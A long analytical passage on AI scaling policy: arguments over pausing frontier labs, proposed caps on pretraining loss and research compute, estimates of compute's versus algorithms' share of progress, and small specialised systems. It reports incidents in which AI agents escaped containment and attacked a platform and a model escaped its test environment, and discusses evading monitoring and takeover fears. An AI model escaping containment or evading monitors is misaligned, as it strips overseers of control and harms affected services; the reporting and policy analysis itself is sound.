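Amodei's stronger argument for not having stopped earlier is that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Current models, he says, are an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. This is a good argument for building models like today's before pausing for long, but it does not justify the speed, because researchers could have learned the same things if those models had been built three years later.

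The 2023 plan also counts against the claim that competition ruled out restraint. In it, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced laboratories might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grew, so the company evidently thought such an agreement was possible.

### Talking a race into being

Critics reply that the labs helped create the race they now cite as an excuse. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can itself create risks, such as encouraging developers to cut corners on safety. In the stag hunt, a lab holds back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. Suppose A and B each think the other is 60% likely to hold back, so both do. Then A's chief executive tells investors that competitors will never slow down and A must win. B lowers its estimate to 40% and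 scales, so the executive's claim helps cause the behavior it predicted.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it was concerned the last stages of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first. Its leaders nevertheless spent the following years asking for money on the grounds that Google was ahead.

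How much talk of a race mattered depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both laboratories scale even if neither mentions a race, and the prospect of selling a useful product would have drawn large companies in anyway. Still, companies that announce a race frighten their competitors and make governments less willing to intervene. Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable.

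### The companies propose to slow down

In 2026 several of the people who had said they must race began asking for limits. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting.

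Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* within days. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, might be able to take over the entire internet. If slowing down gave researchers another year or two before models became critically powerful, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the danger. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

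1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

The first step is meant to make it possible to check the others. The evaluators would work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do at banks, and would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The second step may be illegal, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

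In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law under which companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits that rule out full recursive self-improvement, and it would also pace frontier progress more generally. Karpf objects that Amodei wants to help set the speed of a race his own company leads. A leader has an obvious interest in slowing everyone down at once. This is a reason not to let the industry write the rules alone, but a limit that favours the leader can still be a good one.

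### A limit on loss

Pachocki proposed a more specific limit on 22 November. Laboratories would agree on a level of pretraining loss and other measurements, and none would go past it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Once the field reached a suitable milestone, it would set the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of such a milestone, a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

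Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. 新智元 puts the company's best unreleased model at 0.73. At the rate of decline that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks and 0.68 in about four months. A limit in that range would therefore need to be in place very soon.

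A cap on loss applies however a developer reaches that loss, including through better algorithms, which a cap on compute does not restrict. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thinks limiting loss is much better than limiting compute alone for this reason.

Comparing losses between companies is harder because each laboratory measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 1.0 per token, while if the other divides it into 125, its loss is 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character on a shared test text would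 remove the difference in tokens, but the text would have to stay out of everyone's training data.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he had three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

- Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
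- A company could adjust its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Cheating in this way would cost almost nothing.
- A company that could not improve its pretraining would put more into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

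The last objection is the most serious, because a limit that companies fully obeyed could still make models less safe. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. He wants embedded evaluators and independent testers to check the results, and he suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter cheating. Kaplan's measures cover more of people's concerns than loss does, but they depend more on the judgement of whoever designs the tests. Pachocki had already said that loss should not be the only measure, so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests.

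The exchange was a modest act of cooperation. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, and less than two weeks later a competitor published its own equivalent figures.

### A limit on how laboratories use their chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would limit what companies use their compute for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Those that do would include experiments on algorithms, data generation and the training of stronger models. The company would then publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

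In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Their plan would cap the share spent on capabilities research and let the company use the freed chips for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

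The plan deals well with the argument from supply contracts. A company committed to buying chips can keep buying them and sell more of their output to customers, so restraint need not leave data centres idle. But the plan caps only the share of compute used for capabilities research, so the total amount can still grow. If a company's stock of chips grew to about 4.3 times its original size, 15% of it would provide as much compute for that research as 64% had before. And if the cap ended, the company could switch its other chips back to research almost at once, causing the sort of jump described in the overhang argument.

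Enforcement would be difficult. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the plan's own website, concedes that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They might use outside compute or label capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen think that auditors with further safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. They also want the figures to appear where false statements have legal consequences, such as in financial disclosures.

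A forum post by backslashN raises a related problem for international agreements. Some plans assume that dangerous training needs clusters large enough for inspectors to find. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough. An agreement among the leading companies would then delay dangerous training but wouldn't stop others from doing it.

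### What has been adopted

By early December 2026, no laboratory had agreed with another to limit its loss, its compute or its pace of development. In late September, six technology companies had signed a White House accord that Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the US government was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

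Anthropic has gone furthest towards letting outsiders check. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses how the company allocates compute, among other figures. Anthropic has not committed to a cap, and it expects the figures to change if companies coordinate. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grows. Their essay names no outside body to verify or enforce the ceiling.

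Both companies have also slowed down on their own. Altman and Brockman say that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says the pause followed a series of safety incidents, whereas no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay.

The claim that nobody can stop is too strong, since two of the leading companies paused some of their most important work and neither collapsed. These pauses don't refute the weaker claim that a long pause by one company would be ruinous. OpenAI's revenue has been flat since the month of its pause, although Ghosts in the Machine attributes the shortfall to the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, so the pause may have had little to do with it. A six-week delay is also weak evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped for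 two years.

These events are weaker evidence about the years when scaling became established. In 2020 an agreement would have involved fewer laboratories, but they had no alarming incidents to motivate them and no shared measure on which to base a limit. In March 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories agreed. They could say that no company could risk stopping alone, but they never found out whether they could have stopped together, because they didn't try to arrange it.

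## How much of AI's progress came from compute

From 2020 the leading laboratories used more compute each year and got more out of each unit. The more that better methods contributed to progress, the less a laboratory needed to scale to do well. In February 2026 three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited compute with 80–90% of the performance of the best models, but ten months later Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated. Much of the disagreement arises because they compared different models.

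### Dividing the credit

Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply each other, so it makes sense to count doublings. If compute grows fourfold in a year, it doubles twice. If efficiency grows threefold, it doubles about 1.6 times. Compute then supplied 2 of the 3.6 doublings in effective compute, or 56%. In general,

compute's share = log(growth in compute) ÷ log(growth in effective compute)

With compute growing fourfold a year, roughly the long-run trend, the share depends on how fast efficiency improves:

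| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 3-fold | 56% |
| 4-fold | 50% |
| 6-fold | 44% |
| 20-fold | 32% |
| 50-fold | 26% |

Even very different estimates of efficiency leave compute with a substantial share, as long as compute really did grow fourfold a year.

### The estimate of 80 to 90%

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute from its number of parameters and training tokens. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a test of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

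They then ran a regression that splits each model's score into parts explained by its compute, its release date and its developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. The release date stands for methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer for a company's own "secret sauce", such as better data. The regression uses the log-odds of each score, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, because a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line. By this measure, ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would take it from 50% right to 69%.

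Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. The widely cited 80–90% figure applies only to the best models. Compute accounted for 77% of performance for Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first year of the data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model at the end.

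These percentages divide up a model's whole score, which isn't the same as dividing up the improvement between two models. The paper's coefficients reproduce them if one starts counting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, only twice what AlexNet took in 2012. With such a low starting point, compute was bound to get most of the credit. It is more informative to look at what changed between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5:

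| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Differences between the developers | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding. Compute contributed more than the whole improvement because GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, and shared progress was equivalent to a further 7.5-fold increase. Measured in doublings, compute supplied 81% of the combined growth.

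The 5,000 figure is doubtful. Llama 2 was not at the frontier when it came out in July 2023. GPT-4 had appeared four months earlier and, by outside estimates, took about 25 times as much compute. OpenAI keeps GPT-4.5's compute secret, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they warn is very uncertain. If compute had followed its long-run trend over the nineteen months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, it would have grown about tenfold, and compute's share of the progress would be 53%.

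Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and still found that compute mattered most. But the top model in that version is DeepSeek V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure comes from counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion for each token. The usual method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth as much. With the lower figure, compute would have grown only about fourfold since Llama 2, instead of about seventyfold. By the paper's own estimate of the return to compute, fourfold growth adds about 0.5 in log-odds, less than the 0.7 from shared progress.

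The result also depends on which models are used to estimate the return on compute. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 61 larger models from ten major developers, they found that extra compute helped much less. Their coefficients for that group imply shared progress of about fiftyfold instead of 7.5-fold, though the fiftyfold figure is rough because the sample is small.

They also left out reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. Adding the ten excluded models back reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, but scale remained the largest factor. So 80–90% is best treated as a high estimate for a period that ended as reasoning models were becoming dominant.

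### Reaching an old score with less

Mertens and colleagues found that better methods mattered much more below the frontier. They compared how much compute models needed to score 15% after the correction for guessing. Google's Flan-UL2 reached that score with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with a fiftieth of that. When small developers were included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

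The fiftyfold figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which Nvidia made Minitron 4B. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters and retrained what was left on the larger model's outputs. The compute figure for Minitron matches the 94 billion tokens of retraining. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which took nearly six times as much compute as Flan-UL2. The regression puts Microsoft's models at 60 times the efficiency of those from small developers, but that estimate needs the same caution because Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written.

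### The estimate of sixfold a year

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. To estimate how much compute improves capability when methods stay the same, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way. They credited better methods with any improvement at the frontier that the extra compute could not explain. They excluded distilled models because the compute for a distilled model's final training run does not include the compute used for its teacher model.

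Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, which would mean that compute accounted for 44% of progress. Their capability scores give a similar share, about 45%. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have brought about 0.30 of that.

Estimates of efficiency gains are very uncertain. Efficiency improved fourfold a year if the return to compute is estimated from Llama 2, and twentyfold if it is estimated from Llama 3.1. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. These estimates all depend on twelve models from one company, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 estimate is so different.

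Their estimate is closer to that of Mertens and colleagues than it looks. Shared progress of 7.5-fold over a little more than a year and a half is about 3.5-fold a year, and the sixfold figure also includes improvements that companies kept to themselves. The two teams roughly agree about methods and differ mainly over how much the compute behind the best models grew.

Higher estimates usually measure something different, which is how quickly later models can match a particular earlier one. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a sixtyfold yearly gain this way. One commenter objects that the result depends mainly on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Later developers could match such models with less compute without improving on the best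 methods available when those models were trained.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Outside researchers had to guess how much compute went into Claude, but Kaplan knew. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is itself less than five times the outside estimate for GPT-4. If methods improved sixfold a year for the three years after GPT-4, or about 200-fold in total, compute would account for less than a quarter of the progress. This comparison uses models from two companies and an uncertain rate of improvement, but it shows how much compute's share falls when the final training runs stop growing.

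In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that it expected future models to be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic also made its models more capable with little improvement in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, Radar Digital reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

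Anthropic had just listed its shares and had an interest in appearing efficient, but the disclosure could also bring the company more regulation. McCandlish argues that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

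If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the error would not affect the growth rate. An overestimate matters more for Mertens and colleagues, because they started from an open model whose compute is known and ended with one whose compute is secret. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the estimate, compute's share would fall from 81% to 76%. That correction alone would not show that algorithms dominated the period they studied. Kaplan was writing about a later period, when laboratories were getting large gains from reinforcement learning and, by 2026, from better pretraining too.

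### Methods that pay off only at scale

All of these shares assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important innovations from small models, one at a time, to see how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Others described in the literature multiplied that gain by less than ten, so the total was under a hundredfold. An earlier estimate had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

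Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. The advantage of transformers over the older LSTMs grew with compute. By extrapolating this trend to the size of frontier runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

This is strong evidence for the defenders of scaling. For someone who trained only small models, efficiency improved less than a hundredfold in eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of what the other studies call algorithmic progress was therefore available only to laboratories that also scaled. However, the evidence for the largest runs is extrapolated, because nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a frontier model.

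Davidson uses invented numbers to show how this affects a company's own figures. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports that efficiency has improved a little over threefold. But if it had used its new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. At that scale the improvement is 2.5-fold, and the rest of the reported gain came from using the new methods at a larger scale. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

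Estimates can also err in the other direction, by crediting compute with gains that depended on engineering. As clusters grow, more chips sit waiting for data from the others, and engineers have to work hard to keep them all busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if a company with a growing cluster uses the same percentage of its chips' capacity as last year, an outsider will see growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, even though much of the added hardware would have been useless without that engineering.

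### The compute that finds better methods

The FLOP count of a final training run leaves out much of the compute a laboratory uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and other research.

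Anthropic likewise uses a great deal of compute, even though its final training runs are small. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Part of that went to serving customers, so the total overstates research spending. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

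*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, builds this dependence into a forecast by assuming that spending on compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. Since compute and models' time horizons have both grown exponentially, they conclude that the two growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, so would the time horizon. They apply this to OpenAI's projected compute, which grows more slowly in later years, and find that models that can do month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests.

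If they are right, the half of progress credited to algorithms also required growth in compute. But their result depends heavily on the assumption that compute drives algorithmic progress. Compute and the number of researchers both rose steadily over the same years, so those trends alone can't establish which one was responsible. The model also assumes that AI systems could not speed up research indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips.

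Anthropic's recent history offers a partial test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the speedup. He objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips for experiments, and he models the two together:

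software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Tadepalli's model, if AI tripled the research labour and the chips stayed the same, progress would be 1.8 times as fast. If the chips tripled too, it would be three times as fast. Once he accounts for the extra chips, AI's share of the speedup falls below half. The model's exponents are assumptions, although he says his conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence because Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative.

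The transformer is the best counterexample. Google's researchers trained the larger of their original models in 2017 in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Good ideas can therefore come from small experiments, even if researchers need larger ones to find out how good the ideas are. A company can also buy chips for research without using them for ever larger final training runs. Anthropic did something like this with most of its 2026 models.

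### Chinchilla

Two episodes show how much compute the leading laboratories were wasting. In the first, DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between a model's size and its training data. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in March 2022, concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about three times larger and use about three times the data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model five times larger and using twice the data.

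DeepMind traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which determines how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule regardless of how much data a model would be trained on, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen far enough. This made those runs look worse than they should have and distorted the comparison between model size and the amount of training data.

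DeepMind tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as it had used for Gopher, its largest model at the time. Chinchilla beat Gopher, scoring 67.5% to 60% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Because Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also needed only a quarter of the compute each time someone used it.

According to DeepMind's fitted formula, a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula and put the figure at about half. DeepMind had therefore wasted between half and three quarters of the compute in its largest run, and other laboratories were making the same mistake.

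The waste supports Hao's complaint that the laboratories put speed before efficiency. DeepMind's 400 test models each had less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3, so OpenAI could have looked for the error before training GPT-3, although OpenAI would still have needed enough chips for hundreds of experiments.

Chinchilla is weaker evidence that large-scale compute was unnecessary. Correcting the mistake reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four, which is at most about a year's growth in the compute used to train leading models, and a laboratory could make that saving only once. DeepMind used it to build a better model with the same compute, and at about the same time Google trained PaLM with over four times as much.

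### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Much of the excitement was about V3's training cost of less than $6 million.

The figure is honest, but it covers only the computing used to train V3. That training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The total includes pretraining, further training to handle longer texts, and the final tuning. DeepSeek said plainly that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, on which the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $1 billion. R1's reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek later costed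 at $294,000, is not included either.

Comparing $6 million with an American company's whole budget is therefore misleading. The right comparison is with the cost of another final training run, such as the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's run still cost less, but by a factor of several rather than hundreds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also a later and stronger model than V3.

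Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence of waste, because Meta published its size and data. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times V3's compute, but in DeepSeek's tests it scored 73% on MMLU-Pro and V3 scored 76%. Meta chose not to use a mixture-of-experts design because it wanted training to be stable, and it had enough compute to train a simpler model that needed more of it. DeepSeek had less choice, because American export rules limited it to the H800, a version of Nvidia's leading chip with slower connections between chips. It responded with careful engineering, including lower-precision arithmetic and a way of compressing the model's record of earlier text.

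In 2024 DeepSeek built V3, a model close to the frontier, with much less compute than some of its competitors were using. Hao is right that this more efficient route existed, and part of it had been available for years, since mixture-of-experts language models were not new. But V3's final training run still took ten times as much compute as GPT-3's, and V3 arrived after other companies had shown what such a model could do.

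R1 also gives direct evidence about whether reasoning required scale. DeepSeek tried its reinforcement learning on a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, which then solved 47% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size on R1's answers, it solved about 73%. A small model could therefore reach the higher score, but in these experiments it did so only by learning from a larger one. Longer reinforcement learning on the small model, or a better method, might have closed the gap.

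DeepSeek published its methods, so laboratories with more chips could use them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that an efficiency gain that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. A laboratory with less compute can catch up through efficiency only if its discoveries help it more than they help its competitors, or if it keeps them secret. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't regard ingenuity as a replacement for chips, and said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

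## Whether smaller and specialised systems could have brought the same benefits

DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a fraction of some competitors' compute, but V3 is still a very large general-purpose model. Hao goes further, claiming that small systems, each built for one job, could have delivered the benefits of AI. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, make the best academic case for something like this view, though they claim less than she does. They accept that scale is useful in some cases, but think researchers give it too much attention and value other work too little.

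### Tasks where size stops helping

Varoquaux and colleagues plot performance against model size, memory or training time for six kinds of task, from outlining organs in medical scans to understanding text. The scores rise at first and then level off. A model that needs 1 gigabyte of memory outlines organs well, and 0.7 gigabytes is enough to find objects in photographs. GPT-3 would need about 350 gigabytes. Scores also vary as much among language models of similar size as they do between models of different sizes.

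The medical examples are more telling, because the simple method often does as well as the complicated one. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that runs on a laptop, predicts seizures after epilepsy surgery as well as deep learning does. A well-known study of electronic health records reported good results from deep learning, but its appendices show that logistic regression did equally well. Hospitals have too few patients with any one condition to train a large model, which tends to memorise individual cases. In robotics, a robot learned household tasks such as serving dishes using an image network of only 11 million parameters.

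The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores on any test with a maximum stop rising as models approach it, even if the models are still improving at harder tasks. The examples are also easy for small models because, in each one, someone has already decided exactly what goes in and what should come out. They are good evidence that a lot of useful AI never needed scale, but they don't cover the work people now give to chatbots and coding agents.

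One of the examples is also out of date. The paper cites evidence that methods based on decision trees beat neural networks on tables of data, the kind most businesses keep. In January 2025 Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network that beat those methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. General pretraining on about 130 million artificial tables helped, and the training took only two weeks on eight graphics cards made for video games, which a university could afford.

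The recommendations, which also appear in a 2024 version of the paper, are modest. Researchers should compare every large system with a simpler one, and report its compute, energy and memory. Reviewers should stop asking for experiments more expensive than those already in a study. The field should give as much credit for matching an old result with less compute as for beating it with more. These changes wouldn't prevent anyone from training a giant model, but they would show more often when one was unnecessary.

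### Systems built for one job

Several specialised systems have done valuable work with little compute.

| System | Training data | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, protein shapes | About 170,000 known structures, plus protein sequences | 128 TPU cores for about 11 days | Median error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method |
| Te Hiku Media, Māori speech recognition | About 300 hours of recordings at first | Unpublished | 86% accuracy at first, later 92% |
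| GraphCast, weather | 39 years of weather records | 32 TPUs for about four weeks | Beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| LoRA Land, narrow language tasks | A labelled dataset for each of 31 tasks | One GPU per model, after pretraining | Beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average |

AlphaFold is the best case for specialisation. Jumper and colleagues' 2021 paper describes chips that could have done at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations during training, a fortieth of what GPT-3's training took. Meta later tried something closer to scaling, training language models of up to 15 billion parameters on protein sequences and building a structure predictor, ESMFold, on top of them. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate.

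Few problems are as well prepared as protein structure prediction was. Experimenters had spent fifty years collecting structures, and a regular competition measured progress on proteins whose structures had not yet been published. AlphaFold also came from a laboratory funded by Google, and its network relies on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. It shows that a rich laboratory could produce a great benefit without a giant model, but it is much less clear how many other problems were ready for the same approach.

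Hao's example of a local alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 of them recorded some 300 hours in ten days. OpenAI trained Whisper, its general speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio in nearly a hundred languages. Te Hiku kept control of its recordings, which was a large part of the project's purpose. Its first system used Mozilla's DeepSpeech software, which followed a design from Amodei's former speech group at Baidu, so even this project drew on the work of researchers who were scaling up AI.

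Power grids need forecasts of demand and, increasingly, of wind and sunshine. In a 2014 international competition, Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec came first in forecasting both electricity demand and prices. They used additive models, a statistical method that adds up separate curves for influences such as temperature and time of day, and that an ordinary computer can run. In 2019 DeepMind reported that a neural network trained on weather forecasts and turbine records had raised the value of a group of American wind farms' output by roughly 20%, by letting them promise deliveries a day ahead. That gain was measured against making no promises at all, which is an easy baseline to beat. GraphCast, a weather forecasting model DeepMind published in 2023, has 37 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier language model. I would not expect a language model to replace any of these systems.

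Small language models can do well on narrow tasks too. For *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tuned ten models with 2 to 7 billion parameters separately for each of 31 tasks, such as sorting customer messages or pulling names out of text. Most of the 310 tuned models beat GPT-4 at the task they were tuned for. GPT-4 still did best on six of the 31 tasks, mainly broad ones such as writing Python. Predibase, the company behind the study, sells this kind of tuning. Small models can also take a lot of compute to train. Google trained one of the ten, Gemma 7B, on 6 trillion tokens, which took nearly as much compute as GPT-3.

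### A frugal plan for India

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposes a procedure that favours small systems. The proposal is not government policy. An agency would first write down what a task requires and ask whether it needs AI at all. It would then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement with a safety margin, and anyone who wanted a larger one would have to justify it with test results.

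Their example is an advice service for farmers. A decision tree diagnoses a crop disease from structured data about the soil, and a small language model on a local computer explains the diagnosis in Tamil. Only hard requests would go to a larger model. They also suggest logging every case in which an agency used a frontier model when a smaller one would have been enough. Such a log would be very useful because it would show how often this happens in ordinary work, where we now have only a handful of well-chosen examples.

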